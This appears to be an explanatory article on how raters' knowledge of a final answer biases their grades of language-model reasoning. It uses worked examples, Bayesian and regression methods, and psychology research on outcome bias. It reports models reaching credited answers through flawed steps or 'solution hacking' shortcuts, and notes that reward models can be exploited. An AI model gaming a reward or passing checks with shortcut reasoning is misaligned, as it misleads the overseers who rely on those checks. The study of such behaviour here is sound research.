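# Effects of final-answer correctness on human ratings of model reasoning

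## How people grade a model's reasoning, and where the final answer comes in

Language models usually write out their working before they answer a mathematics or science problem. AI companies and research groups pay people to grade that working, and use the grades to test and train models. Graders often know whether the final answer is right, or can easily find out. The questions are whether people grade the same reasoning more favourably when its answer is right, how large the difference is, when it counts as an error, and how training on such grades affects a model.

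A reasoning trace is the steps a model writes out, and the final answer is the conclusion they lead to. The reference answer is the answer the problem setter considers correct. A rater is a person who grades a trace, and a model grader is a model that does the same.

### One problem, four traces

A baker fills 6 boxes with 8 rolls each and then sells 10 of the rolls. How many rolls are left? A model might write any of these:

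| Kind of trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps, right answer | 6 × 8 = 48 | 48 − 10 = 38 | 38 |
| Flawed steps, right answer | 6 × 8 = 46 | 46 − 10 = 38 | 38 |
| Flawed steps, wrong answer | 6 × 8 = 46 | 46 − 10 = 36 | 36 |
| Sound steps, slip in the last line | 6 × 8 = 48 | 48 − 10 = 38 | 83 |

The flawed solution that reaches the correct answer, 38, gets a product that is two too low, then makes a subtraction error that adds two, so the errors cancel. The flawed solution that reaches 36 makes only the first error. The model that answered 83 worked everything out correctly, then swapped the two digits of its answer.

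A trace is sound if all its steps hold, and flawed if it has at least one real error or gap, whatever the final answer. By that definition, the trace ending in 83 is sound. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, instead count the line that states the answer as one more step, which would make the swapped digits a reasoning error. This difference affects few traces in practice. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark errors in model solutions to mathematics problems, and fewer than 1% of cases combined a wrong answer with steps that the experts found correct.

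Right answers from flawed steps are much more common, and the flaws are seldom as simple as two arithmetic errors that cancel. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) lists memorised problems and lucky guesses as other causes. Uesato and colleagues give a real example, in which a model has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model multiplied correctly to get 6 and then 12, but along the way it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", which means nothing. Some raters would presumably excuse that as clumsy wording.

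Some cases are harder to grade because the reasoning contains no false statements. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, saw that the primes must lie near 200,162, and tried nearby odd numbers until a product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as "solution hacking" because the solution never uses the number theory that the problem was meant to test, but a rater who looks only for false statements would pass it.

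### The forms a rating takes

The most detailed way to grade a model's reasoning is to have people rate every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 of these ratings on 75,000 solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They instructed labellers to rate a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise.

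Such verdicts become hard to define after a mistake. In the trace that ends in 36, the line 46 − 10 = 36 is correct arithmetic on a number that should not be there, and a rater could defend either mark. Many projects therefore ask only for the first error. Zheng and colleagues had experts give the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there was none. Lightman and colleagues did nearly the same in the main phase of their work, where raters stopped at the first negative step. Uesato and colleagues asked for the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step with incorrect information or one that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. The second half of that definition depends partly on the outcome, because a rater cannot apply it without some idea of the correct solution.

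Finding the first error is difficult even for specialists. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 physics traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. Raters are surest about the final answer, so some may use it to settle doubts about the steps, though these figures do not test that.

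A rater can also give the whole trace one score instead of grading each step. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, used a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the reasoning had no flaws. With an overall score, the rater decides how much each part of the work counts. Someone grading the trace with the cancelling errors might take a point off for carelessness and give the remaining points because the final answer, 38, is correct, or might give it nothing.

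The last common form is a preference between two traces. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged each pair of model responses. They chose among six options, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, or rejected both. Only some of the requests were reasoning problems. When only one of two traces reaches the right answer, raters can prefer it for that reason before reading any steps. Researchers can remove this difference to compare the reasoning alone, as in a comparison described in *The Weakest Link* (2026), which was limited to pairs in which both solutions reached the correct answer. A model chose between the solutions, and human annotation served as a check on the model.

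### How ratings become training signals

People cannot grade every trace that a training run produces, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict the grades people would give. A process reward model learns from step labels and scores each step of new traces. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get one score for the whole trace. If their model gave the step 6 × 8 = 46 a 0.1 chance of being correct and the step 46 − 10 = 38 a 0.2 chance, the trace would score 0.02, even though its final answer is right.

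Developers can have a model write many solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest such score, or they can use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce whatever scores higher. They can also base the reward more directly on ratings of whole traces. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to reproduce the mathematicians' scores, rewarding it with one minus the gap between its score and theirs. They then used the verifier's score for each proof to reward the model that wrote it.

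The alternative is to ignore the steps and reward the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a checker finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. It defines a process reward as a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, in which each term scores one step given the problem and the steps before it. Under the outcome reward, both traces that end in 38 earn 1, so training reinforces the cancelling errors as much as the sound steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that when a model is trained on checkable answers, no part of the reward depends on the reasoning.

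Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. A model that learned only from whether its final answers were right had an answer error rate of 23.5%, similar to the 22.3% for a model that learned to imitate human-written solutions. Among solutions with right answers, raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained model. These percentages are averages over raters, who often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters marked gives 7.9% and 4.8%, and counting any error that either rater marked gives 31.7% and 18.0%. The answer-trained model had more faulty solutions by every count, but the gap ranged from 3.1 to 13.7 percentage points depending on how the raters' disagreements were handled.

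On harder competition problems, Lightman and colleagues had reward models pick from a large pool of solutions to each problem. Their process reward model, trained on feedback about each step, picked a solution with the correct answer for 78% of the problems, a much higher rate than a reward model trained on final answers. Step feedback can therefore help even when only the final answer is graded.

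Process supervision has drawbacks, though. An outcome reward is hard to cheat when the answer checker is reliable, but a process reward model is itself trained and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, can be biased or exploited. Biased raters are one possible source of that bias. Human step labels are also expensive. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe process reward models as a key component of current systems and human step annotation as difficult to scale.

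Much recent work tries to replace human raters with automatic labels. Math-Shepherd labels a step by how often continuations from it reach the correct answer, so the label depends on the final answer before any person has seen the step. Shao and colleagues replaced their human scorers with an automatic procedure in the last two rounds of training, and found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys comparisons with more mixed results, in which automatic step labels can still lag behind human ones. In both cases human judgement is the standard of comparison, so a bias in it would matter even where machines now do most of the labelling.

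### How a rater comes to know the answer

The simplest way for raters to learn the correct answer is to be shown it. Lightman and colleagues gave their raters the reference answer, as did the audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), where people compared two anonymous responses. Other projects, including those of Uesato and Zheng, supplied a full worked solution. This shows a method as well as a result, so raters may mark down a trace that uses a different method.

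A rater can also work out the answer. Anyone who grades the problem about the rolls will arrive at 38 without meaning to. On a longer problem, the rater may solve it first and then check whether the trace reaches the same answer, as Sun and colleagues observed model graders doing. Looking things up has much the same effect, and Wang and colleagues let their raters check facts with a search engine.

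A rater can judge some final answers by recognition, without solving the problem. A physicist knows many standard results on sight, and a contestant knows what an olympiad answer tends to look like. Raters can also recognize an impossible answer, such as 83 rolls left out of 48. If two traces end in the same unusual number, a rater comparing them has some reason to think it correct. In a proof problem, the conclusion is given in the question, so the rater knows from the start that every attempt ends in the right place.

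Raters who are not given the reference answer or the worked solution may still find out whether the final answer is right, depending on the problem and their skill. Withholding this material therefore does not by itself make a rating answer-blind, meaning made without knowing whether the final answer is right. The answer raters take to be correct may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

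### The traces that an answer check cannot catch

An outcome effect is any difference in how people rate the same reasoning that comes from knowing whether its answer is right. Outcome bias is only the part of that difference that the answer's value as evidence does not justify. Either could in principle affect the rating of every trace in the table. For instance, a rater might grade the sound steps that end in 83 too harshly, and a model trained on such ratings would then learn to avoid good reasoning.

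Flawed traces whose errors cancel out to give the right answer matter most, because comparing the final answer with the reference answer never catches them. That comparison does expose wrong answers, whatever the rater thought of the steps. Only someone reading the steps, or a model grader, can catch the cancelling errors, and in many systems the model grader has learned to grade from human labels.

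A substantial share of the traces that pass an answer check contain flawed reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues sorted 237 physics traces by three leading models into 130 with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer and a reasoning error. About one in six of the traces with a right answer was therefore flawed. Ren and colleagues measured how many credited answers relied on invalid shortcuts, and the share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their automatic detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed.

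The share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning also rises with difficulty. In the solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected, experts found errors in 3.5% of those with right answers to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those with right answers in the hardest olympiad-level set. The models that wrote those solutions date from 2024, but Ren and colleagues found the same trend in much newer models, with shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

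Raters are also least sure of themselves on hard problems. Among the flawed solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts all agreed on where the error was in 66.7% of cases at grade-school level and 47.8% at the hardest level. These experts, who held or were studying for doctorates in mathematics, said they hesitated over steps when they did not know how the problem should be solved. Raters are most tempted to rely on a known right answer when they are unsure in this way, and on hard problems a right answer is also most likely to come from flawed reasoning.

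## When a right answer is fair evidence, and how bias is measured

A rater who doubts a step and then learns that the final answer is right will probably think better of the step. This outcome effect can be entirely reasonable, because sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, which makes the answer some evidence about the steps. To show outcome bias, a researcher has to know how much the answer should have changed the rating as well as how much it did.

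### How much evidence a right answer provides

Suppose 700 of 1,000 traces are sound. If sound traces reach the right answer 95% of the time and flawed traces reach it 25% of the time, then 665 sound traces and 75 flawed ones end in the right answer. A rater who knows only that a trace's answer is right should put the chance that the trace is sound at 665/740, or about 90%. Only 35 of the 260 traces with wrong answers are sound, so a rater who knows only that the answer is wrong should put the chance at about 13%.

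Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same figures in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds of soundness after a right answer = odds before × P(right answer | sound) ÷ P(right answer | flawed)

Before the answer is checked, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. A right answer multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.25 = 3.8, giving odds of 8.87, or a probability of 90%. A wrong answer multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 1/15, so at these rates it is much stronger evidence than a right one.

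A rater who has read the steps should start from their own estimate of whether the steps are sound, not from the average for the collection. Someone who found the steps hard to follow and gave them a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 79% after learning that the answer is right.

The ratio depends mostly on how often flawed traces still reach the right answer. If they did so 60% of the time, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, and a right answer would raise the chance that a trace is sound from 70% to only 79%. Real collections vary a lot. Most right answers came from sound reasoning in the physics traces of Yeadon and colleagues, but fewer than half did in the hardest set of Zheng and colleagues.

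How well a right answer indicates sound reasoning varies even more between single problems. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) grades each model's answer and justification separately, and includes a problem that four of eight models answered correctly, all with incorrect justifications. On a problem like that, a right answer is no evidence of sound reasoning, and a rater who relies on the average across all problems will trust it too much.

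Wrong answers are weaker evidence of faulty reasoning in some kinds of task than in others. In the mathematics solutions studied by Zheng and colleagues, a wrong answer almost never followed correct steps. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which also coded answers and reasoning separately, found that on riddles with no trick, seven of the eight models reasoned correctly more often than they answered correctly, by as much as 20 percentage points. A fair number of the wrong answers to those riddles must therefore have followed correct reasoning, so a rater should treat them as weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than wrong answers in mathematics.

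### The dispute over judging by outcomes

Psychologists argued over whether a good outcome is fair evidence of a good decision long before language models existed, mostly about decisions such as whether to operate on a patient. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) sorted the relevant information by who has it. Actor information is known only to the person making the decision. Judge information, which usually includes the outcome, is known only to the person who evaluates the decision later. Joint information is known to both.

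If a surgeon knew things about the patient that the person judging the decision does not, a successful operation is a reason to think those things were favourable. When people have little else to go on, it is also reasonable for them to suspect that a disaster followed from a bad decision. Baron and Hershey therefore held that showing people use outcomes does not establish a bias. In their own experiments, they told people the probabilities the decision-maker had faced. People could then learn nothing more of relevance from the outcome about what the decision-maker knew, so any effect it still had would count as bias.

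Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by outcomes is justified. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, describes them as criticising research on the subject for failing to establish a bias. Lipshitz answered that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, and that researchers can study judgement by outcomes whether or not it is a bias.

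Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of arguing from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". The probabilistic version would presumably be that good decisions usually lead to good outcomes, this outcome was good, so this decision was probably good. That argument fails because it leaves out how common good decisions are. If only 10% of traces were sound, a right answer would raise the chance of soundness to about 30%, and the trace would still probably be flawed. But a right answer does make soundness more likely than it was before, whenever sound traces reach right answers more often than flawed ones do. Lipshitz's objection therefore applies to raters who treat a right answer as proof of sound reasoning, but not to those who give it its proper weight.

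The other part of the reply is easier to accept. A developer who trains a model on human grades needs to know how much the grades depend on the final answer, whether or not each rater was reasonable. In *The outcome effect*, a review of accounting research, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) likewise consider how outcomes influence judgement, whether or not that influence is proper. They also ask how evaluators could keep the relevant information in an outcome without misusing it.

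A rater grading a trace has everything the model wrote, so the rater lacks little of the information the model used, apart from any work it did without writing it down. By the 1988 argument, the final answer should then add almost nothing. The philosopher Brian Hedden disagrees in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think the evidence pointed more strongly to something once one knows it is true. Hedden argues that this is often rational even for someone who has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports.

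In one of Hedden's examples, a person knows that some premises entail either a claim or its opposite, but can't work out which because the problem is too hard. If the person then learns that the claim is true, they should conclude that the premises entail it. Raters of olympiad proofs or research-level physics are often in a similar position, because they can read every line and still not know whether one follows from another.

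Hedden does not defend every such shift, since people can shift further than the outcome warrants, or for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a wish for closure. One objection is that a perfectly rational judge would never be unsure what the evidence supports. Hedden doubts this, and adds that even if it were true, people who are unsure would still be right to adjust to the outcome. So when the material is difficult, Baron and Hershey's test needs to require that the judge can tell what the relevant information implies, as well as having all of it.

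### When the rater has already found an error

That condition is easy to meet in the problem about the rolls. A rater who sees 6 × 8 = 46 in the trace that ends in 38 knows that a step is false, so the trace is flawed. The odds that it is sound are zero, and multiplying them by 3.8 still gives zero. The right answer shows that something later must have cancelled the error, but the step is still false. If learning the answer leads this rater to call the trace sound, the rating shows outcome bias.

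On harder problems a rater may only suspect an error. Under the rates above, a rater who is 95% sure that a trace is flawed, and then learns that its answer is right, should raise their estimate of the chance that the trace is sound from 5% to about 17%. The change should be larger if the suspected mistake would have directly changed the answer, since the right answer then suggests that the rater has misread something, and it is sensible to reread the step. If the rater confirms that the step is false, the answer no longer has any bearing on whether the trace is sound.

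Bias is harder to define for an overall mark than for a verdict on each step, because some marking schemes give credit for a right answer, and a rater who follows one is doing the job correctly. Baron and Hershey distinguished an outcome's influence on what people believe about a decision from its direct influence on how they evaluate it. In the same way, a right answer might persuade a rater that a doubtful step is correct, or the rater might give a better mark while still thinking the step is wrong. Researchers cannot distinguish these two effects from overall marks alone, so it helps to ask raters for step labels too.

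### When a reasonable inference spoils the label

If raters apply Bayes' theorem correctly to the final answer, their beliefs about the traces will be more accurate, but their labels may still be worse for training. This is because the developer usually has an answer check already and is paying for information about the steps.

Forensic scientists call this problem the criminalist's paradox. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) describes a fingerprint examiner who has a poor-quality print and knows that a DNA test implicates the suspect. DNA tests are more reliable than fingerprint comparison, so an examiner who uses the DNA result will be right more often. But the court also hears the DNA result, and if it treats the fingerprint match as separate evidence, it counts part of the DNA evidence twice.

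The same thing can happen with traces. In the collection of 1,000, a rater who reads no steps and passes every trace with a right answer would correctly pass 665 sound traces and correctly fail 225 flawed ones, for 89% accuracy. Anyone who already had the answer check would learn nothing from this rater's labels, because they would repeat it exactly. The rater would also pass all 75 flawed traces that reach the right answer.

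A DNA result is separate from the fingerprint, whereas a final answer comes out of the steps, so the comparison with forensics is not exact. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, defines information as relevant to an examiner's task if it changes the probability of the observed patterns given that the prints do, or do not, come from the same source. A final answer partly meets this standard. If a flawed trace ends in the right answer, its flaw is more likely to be a gap, an unjustified guess or a pair of cancelling errors than one simple slip, and a rater who knows this can look for those flaws. Knowing the answer can therefore help raters evaluate the steps, but they can also rely on it instead of evaluating the steps. A study that only records whether ratings went up cannot distinguish these effects.

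### Ways to isolate the effect of the answer

The easiest way to measure bias is to compare existing grades for traces with right answers and traces with wrong ones, but traces with right answers really are better on average. In the invented collection, a perfect rater who never saw an answer would pass 90% of the traces with right answers and 13% of those with wrong answers, a gap of 76 percentage points with no outcome effect.

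Researchers can try to remove this confound by comparing only traces that experts judged equally good. This works if the experts judged the steps without knowing the answer. The labellers in the studies by Lightman and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues did know it, so any effect of the outcome on their labels would carry over into the adjustment.

Sport offers a way around the problem. Ferguson (2021), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes*, compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses, when the quality of play should have been about the same. Coaches gave sharply lower ratings after narrow losses. This method is hard to apply to mathematics because most answers have no margin of victory, although a slip in copying the last line is close to a narrow loss.

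A more general solution is to construct cases that pair both good and bad reasoning with both right and wrong conclusions. *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others* (Anderson, Leventhal and colleagues, 2019) did this with a fictitious doctor who had to say whether a woman was carrying one baby or twins. At least 90% of pregnancies in each case were single, and the test was only 70% or 75% accurate, so "one baby" was always the more reasonable diagnosis. The 98 student participants learned whether the diagnosis had turned out to be correct, then judged whether it had been reasonable.

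The students judged a diagnosis reasonable about 59% of the time when it was unreasonable but proved correct, and about 54% of the time when it was reasonable but proved wrong. They had the base rates and the test's accuracy in front of them, but combining the two takes some skill, so Hedden's defence might apply to part of the effect. They were also judging a diagnosis rather than a chain of written steps.

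The four combinations of sound or flawed steps with a right or wrong answer are much harder to build in mathematics, because the answer follows from the steps. The trace that ends in 36 has one error, and the trace that reaches 38 from 6 × 8 = 46 has two. If raters prefer one to the other, the number of errors could be the reason. Sound steps so rarely lead to a wrong answer that a researcher has to create such traces, for instance by changing 38 to 83 on the last line.

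Sun and colleagues left that combination out of their experiment, in which both people and models graded solutions. The flaws in their solutions also differed depending on whether the final answer was right or wrong. They made the flawed solutions with right answers by shuffling or deleting steps, removing information from the question, or having a model write a circular argument. For the ones with wrong answers, they had a model write a plausible mistake. A difference in grading between the two sets could therefore come from the answers or from how easy the flaws were to spot.

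Changing only the final answer deals with that confound. Sun and colleagues did this in a separate test on models, using only flawed solutions that the models had already passed. However, the changed answer can contradict the reasoning. If the last step is 48 − 10 = 38 and the answer line gives 39, a rater might mark the trace down for the contradiction without knowing which number is right. Researchers could avoid this by cutting off the last lines and telling raters how the solution ended, provided that the remaining steps do not already reveal the answer.

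A researcher can also keep the trace fixed and vary what the rater knows, by showing the reference answer to only a random half of the raters. Both groups grade identical traces, so differences in quality cannot explain a difference in ratings. The results for right and wrong answers have to be analyzed separately, because if raters became more lenient in one case and harsher in the other, the overall average might not change.

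Raters who do not see the reference answer may still work it out, which makes the measured effect too small. Suppose 60% of them do, and the pass rate is 8 percentage points higher in the group that saw the answer. The whole difference comes from the 40% who would not otherwise have known the answer, so the effect on those raters is 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 percentage points. This assumes that the reference answer affects ratings only by letting raters know whether the trace's final answer is correct. A full worked solution would break that assumption because it also shows a method.

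Researchers can instead have each rater grade a trace, reveal the answer, and ask for a second grade, so that they compare two grades from the same person on the same trace. But people often notice new things on a second reading, and some will change a grade just because they were asked to reconsider. Researchers need a control group that grades twice without the reveal to measure these effects. If the pass rate rises by 12 points with the reveal and by 4 points without it, the estimated effect of the reveal is 8 points. Raters may also stick to their first grade to look consistent, and the control group does not correct for that.

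### Whether each rater should see both outcomes

The same concern about consistency applies whenever one person grades two matching cases, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, many people said they remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them regardless of the outcome. Such a study can therefore find a smaller effect than the same people would show in ordinary work, where they see each case once. Some raters may also guess what the study is about.

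Showing every rater both versions makes the estimate more precise, because comparing each rater's two grades removes differences in how strict raters are. If a person's two grades have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs only a quarter as many people as one in which each person sees a single version.

A compromise is to have each rater grade many traces, some with the answer known and some without, but never the same trace twice. The researcher rotates the traces across raters so that every trace is graded in both conditions. Sun and colleagues used a similar rotation so that nobody saw the same problem in two tasks. Raters then cannot repeat an earlier grade of the same trace, though they may still notice that they know the answer only some of the time.

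### A regression for the outcome effect

In such a study, each rater grades several traces and several raters grade each trace, so the grades are not independent. A strict rater gives low grades to many traces, and an error that is hard to see affects every rater's grade of that trace. Sun and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare people's accuracy on different tasks, which treats every grade as an independent observation. Their 195 participants each graded nine solutions, so the test may have overstated how certain the differences were.

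A mixed-effects logistic regression allows for both kinds of dependence. For traces that reach the right answer, it could take this form:

log odds that rater i passes trace j = α + βSⱼ + γKᵢⱼ + δSⱼKᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here S is 1 for a sound trace and 0 for a flawed one, and K is 1 if the rater knows that the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The rater effect u measures how lenient each rater is, and the item effect v measures how easy each trace is to pass. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions. *The Riddle Riddle* uses a simpler regression of this type, with a random effect for each set of riddles.

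The outcome coefficient, γ, is the change in the log odds that a rater passes a flawed trace when the rater knows its answer is right, for the same rater and trace. For a sound trace, the change is γ + δ. If raters pass 30% of flawed traces without knowing the answer and 50% when they know it is right, then γ is about 0.85 before any adjustment for raters and items, and the odds of a pass are 2.3 times as high.

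The regression coefficient measures the effect of knowing the answer only if the researcher randomly assigned who would know it. Even then, it measures the whole effect, including any part that is justified because the answer is evidence about the reasoning.

To estimate the bias alone, a researcher could ask raters how likely each trace is to be sound, before and after they learn whether its answer is right. In the invented collection, a right answer should raise a rater's log odds that the trace is sound by the natural logarithm of 3.8, about 1.34. Any increase beyond that would be outcome bias. Setting this benchmark would require good estimates of how often sound and flawed traces reach right answers on the problems being rated, and the riddles and the physics traces suggest that those rates differ between tasks.

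δ, which compares the effect on sound and flawed traces, also needs careful interpretation because the result can depend on the scale. Suppose that knowing the answer raises the pass rate from 80% to 92% for sound traces and from 30% to 50% for flawed ones. The flawed traces gain more in percentage points (20 against 12), but the sound traces gain more in log odds (1.06 against 0.85). Anderson and colleagues found that whether a diagnosis was reasonable mattered more to their students' ratings when it had proved wrong, but they warned that this pattern might be an artefact of the rating scale.

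### Sensitivity and threshold

Researchers can use signal detection theory to test whether knowing the answer makes raters worse at spotting flaws or just more willing to pass traces. The theory assumes that each trace gives the rater some impression of quality, and that sound traces make a better impression on average, though some flawed traces seem better than some sound ones. In this model, the rater passes any trace whose impression is above some threshold.

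Let H be the share of sound traces that raters pass and F the share of flawed traces that they pass. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d′, and threshold, written c, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means raters are better at telling sound traces from flawed ones. A lower c means they pass traces of both kinds more readily. When c is zero, they are as likely to fail a sound trace as to pass a flawed one.

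The table applies these formulas to the pass rates from the previous example, for traces that all reach the right answer. It also gives the percentage of correct verdicts for collections with different shares of sound traces.

| | Raters who do not know the answer is right | Raters who know it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sound traces passed | 80% | 92% |
| Flawed traces passed | 30% | 50% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.41 |
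| Threshold, c | −0.16 | −0.70 |
| Accuracy if 50% are sound | 75% | 71% |
| Accuracy if 62.5% are sound | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy if 90% are sound | 79% | 88% |

Sensitivity hardly changes, but the threshold falls a long way: raters who know the answer distinguish sound traces from flawed ones about as well, but pass many more of both. Overall accuracy doesn't show this shift clearly because the extra sound traces passed offset the extra flawed ones. Depending on the proportion of sound traces, the same change in behaviour can look harmful, neutral or helpful. In the collection where 90% are sound, accuracy rises by 9 percentage points even though the share of flawed traces that raters pass rises from 30% to 50%.

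Mixing traces with right and wrong answers can also inflate measured sensitivity. The rater who reads no steps and passes every right answer would pass 95% of the sound traces in the invented collection and 25% of the flawed ones. That gives a d′ of 2.32, compared with 1.37 for people who read the steps. Yet among traces with right answers, this rater passes everything and cannot tell sound reasoning from flawed. Researchers therefore have to calculate sensitivity separately for right and wrong answers.

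A lower threshold makes each pass less informative. In the table, a sound trace is 2.7 times as likely to pass as a flawed one when raters do not know the answer, but only 1.8 times as likely when they do. Using a model fitted to data on examiners' accuracy, Thompson found that the effect can be much more severe in fingerprint work. At the examiners' usual threshold, a reported match was about 500 times as likely if the prints came from the same source as if they came from different sources. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation cut that to about 250. The direction of this effect carries over to trace ratings, but the figures do not, because Thompson assumed the size of the shift and trace raters make false passes far more often than fingerprint examiners make false matches.

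These formulas assume that impressions of sound and flawed traces vary by the same amount. If they don't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Anderson and colleagues checked this assumption by plotting correct approvals against mistaken ones at different levels of confidence. Equal variation would produce symmetrical curves, but theirs were asymmetrical, so they did not use signal detection measures. Studies of trace ratings can run the same check if they ask raters how sure they are.

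A lower threshold does not by itself prove outcome bias either. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the most accurate threshold is minus the logarithm of the odds that a trace is sound, divided by d′. With a d′ of 1.37, that is −0.62 when 70% of traces are sound, and −1.59 when a right answer raises the chance of soundness to 90%. The raters in the table, at −0.70, lowered their threshold less than they should have if accuracy were the only aim. A rater who lowered it to −1.59 would be right more often, but would pass about 82% of the flawed traces that reached the right answer.

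## How people judge decisions, arguments and student work

Most evidence on how outcomes affect people's judgement comes from outside AI. Psychologists have asked people to judge medical decisions, bets and logical arguments, and education researchers have asked physics teachers to grade students' solutions. How far the results apply to ratings of model reasoning depends on how similar the tasks are.

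### Decisions that turned out well or badly

In the first of their five experiments, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another, placed well apart in the series, the man died. The students rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and Baron and Hershey reminded them in the instructions to judge "the quality of thinking that went into it".

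On average, the students rated the same decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the matched pairs, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and both the same in the rest. The effect also appeared when the patient made the decision, so it can't come entirely from students suspecting that the physician knew something more.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had favoured the successful decisions, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. Though the sample is very small, the result is a reason to be wary when raters say a known answer did not influence them.

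The other four experiments varied what people judged and how they expressed it:

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Advantage of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 points |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 points for decisions, 3.4 for competence |
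| 5 | 111 | Willingness to let another student choose for them | More willing after wins, less willing after losses |

The outcomes of Baron and Hershey's gambles could reveal little about the decisions, because Baron and Hershey told people to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each gamble and that the person choosing had no extra information. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. People rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. They also rated a cautious choice more favourably when they learned that the rejected gamble would have lost.

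In the fifth experiment, nobody saw both outcomes of the same choice. Another student twice chose a deck and drew a card from it, and a red card won $20 for both the student and the participant. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In two of the four conditions, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching was sensible after a loss, because a black card suggested that the unknown deck had few red ones, and less sensible after a win. Yet 13 of the 29 people who saw the student win became more willing to let that student choose for them, and only one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the student lose, three became more willing and 12 less. Few people mentioned what the first card revealed about the deck, so most had probably missed this reason for switching and judged the student by the outcome.

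Baron and Hershey suggested that people rely too heavily on the generally sound rule that bad outcomes are a sign of bad decisions. They also suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it, as a death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of surgery. To test this, they had people rate the importance of various considerations. When a physician's decision to operate turned out well, people gave more weight to the considerations in its favour. This did not happen with patients' decisions or decisions about diagnostic tests, so attention can explain only part of the effect of outcomes on people's judgments.

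### A larger replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance and showed each person only one version of the case. The table compares their results with the original ratings of the same case. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

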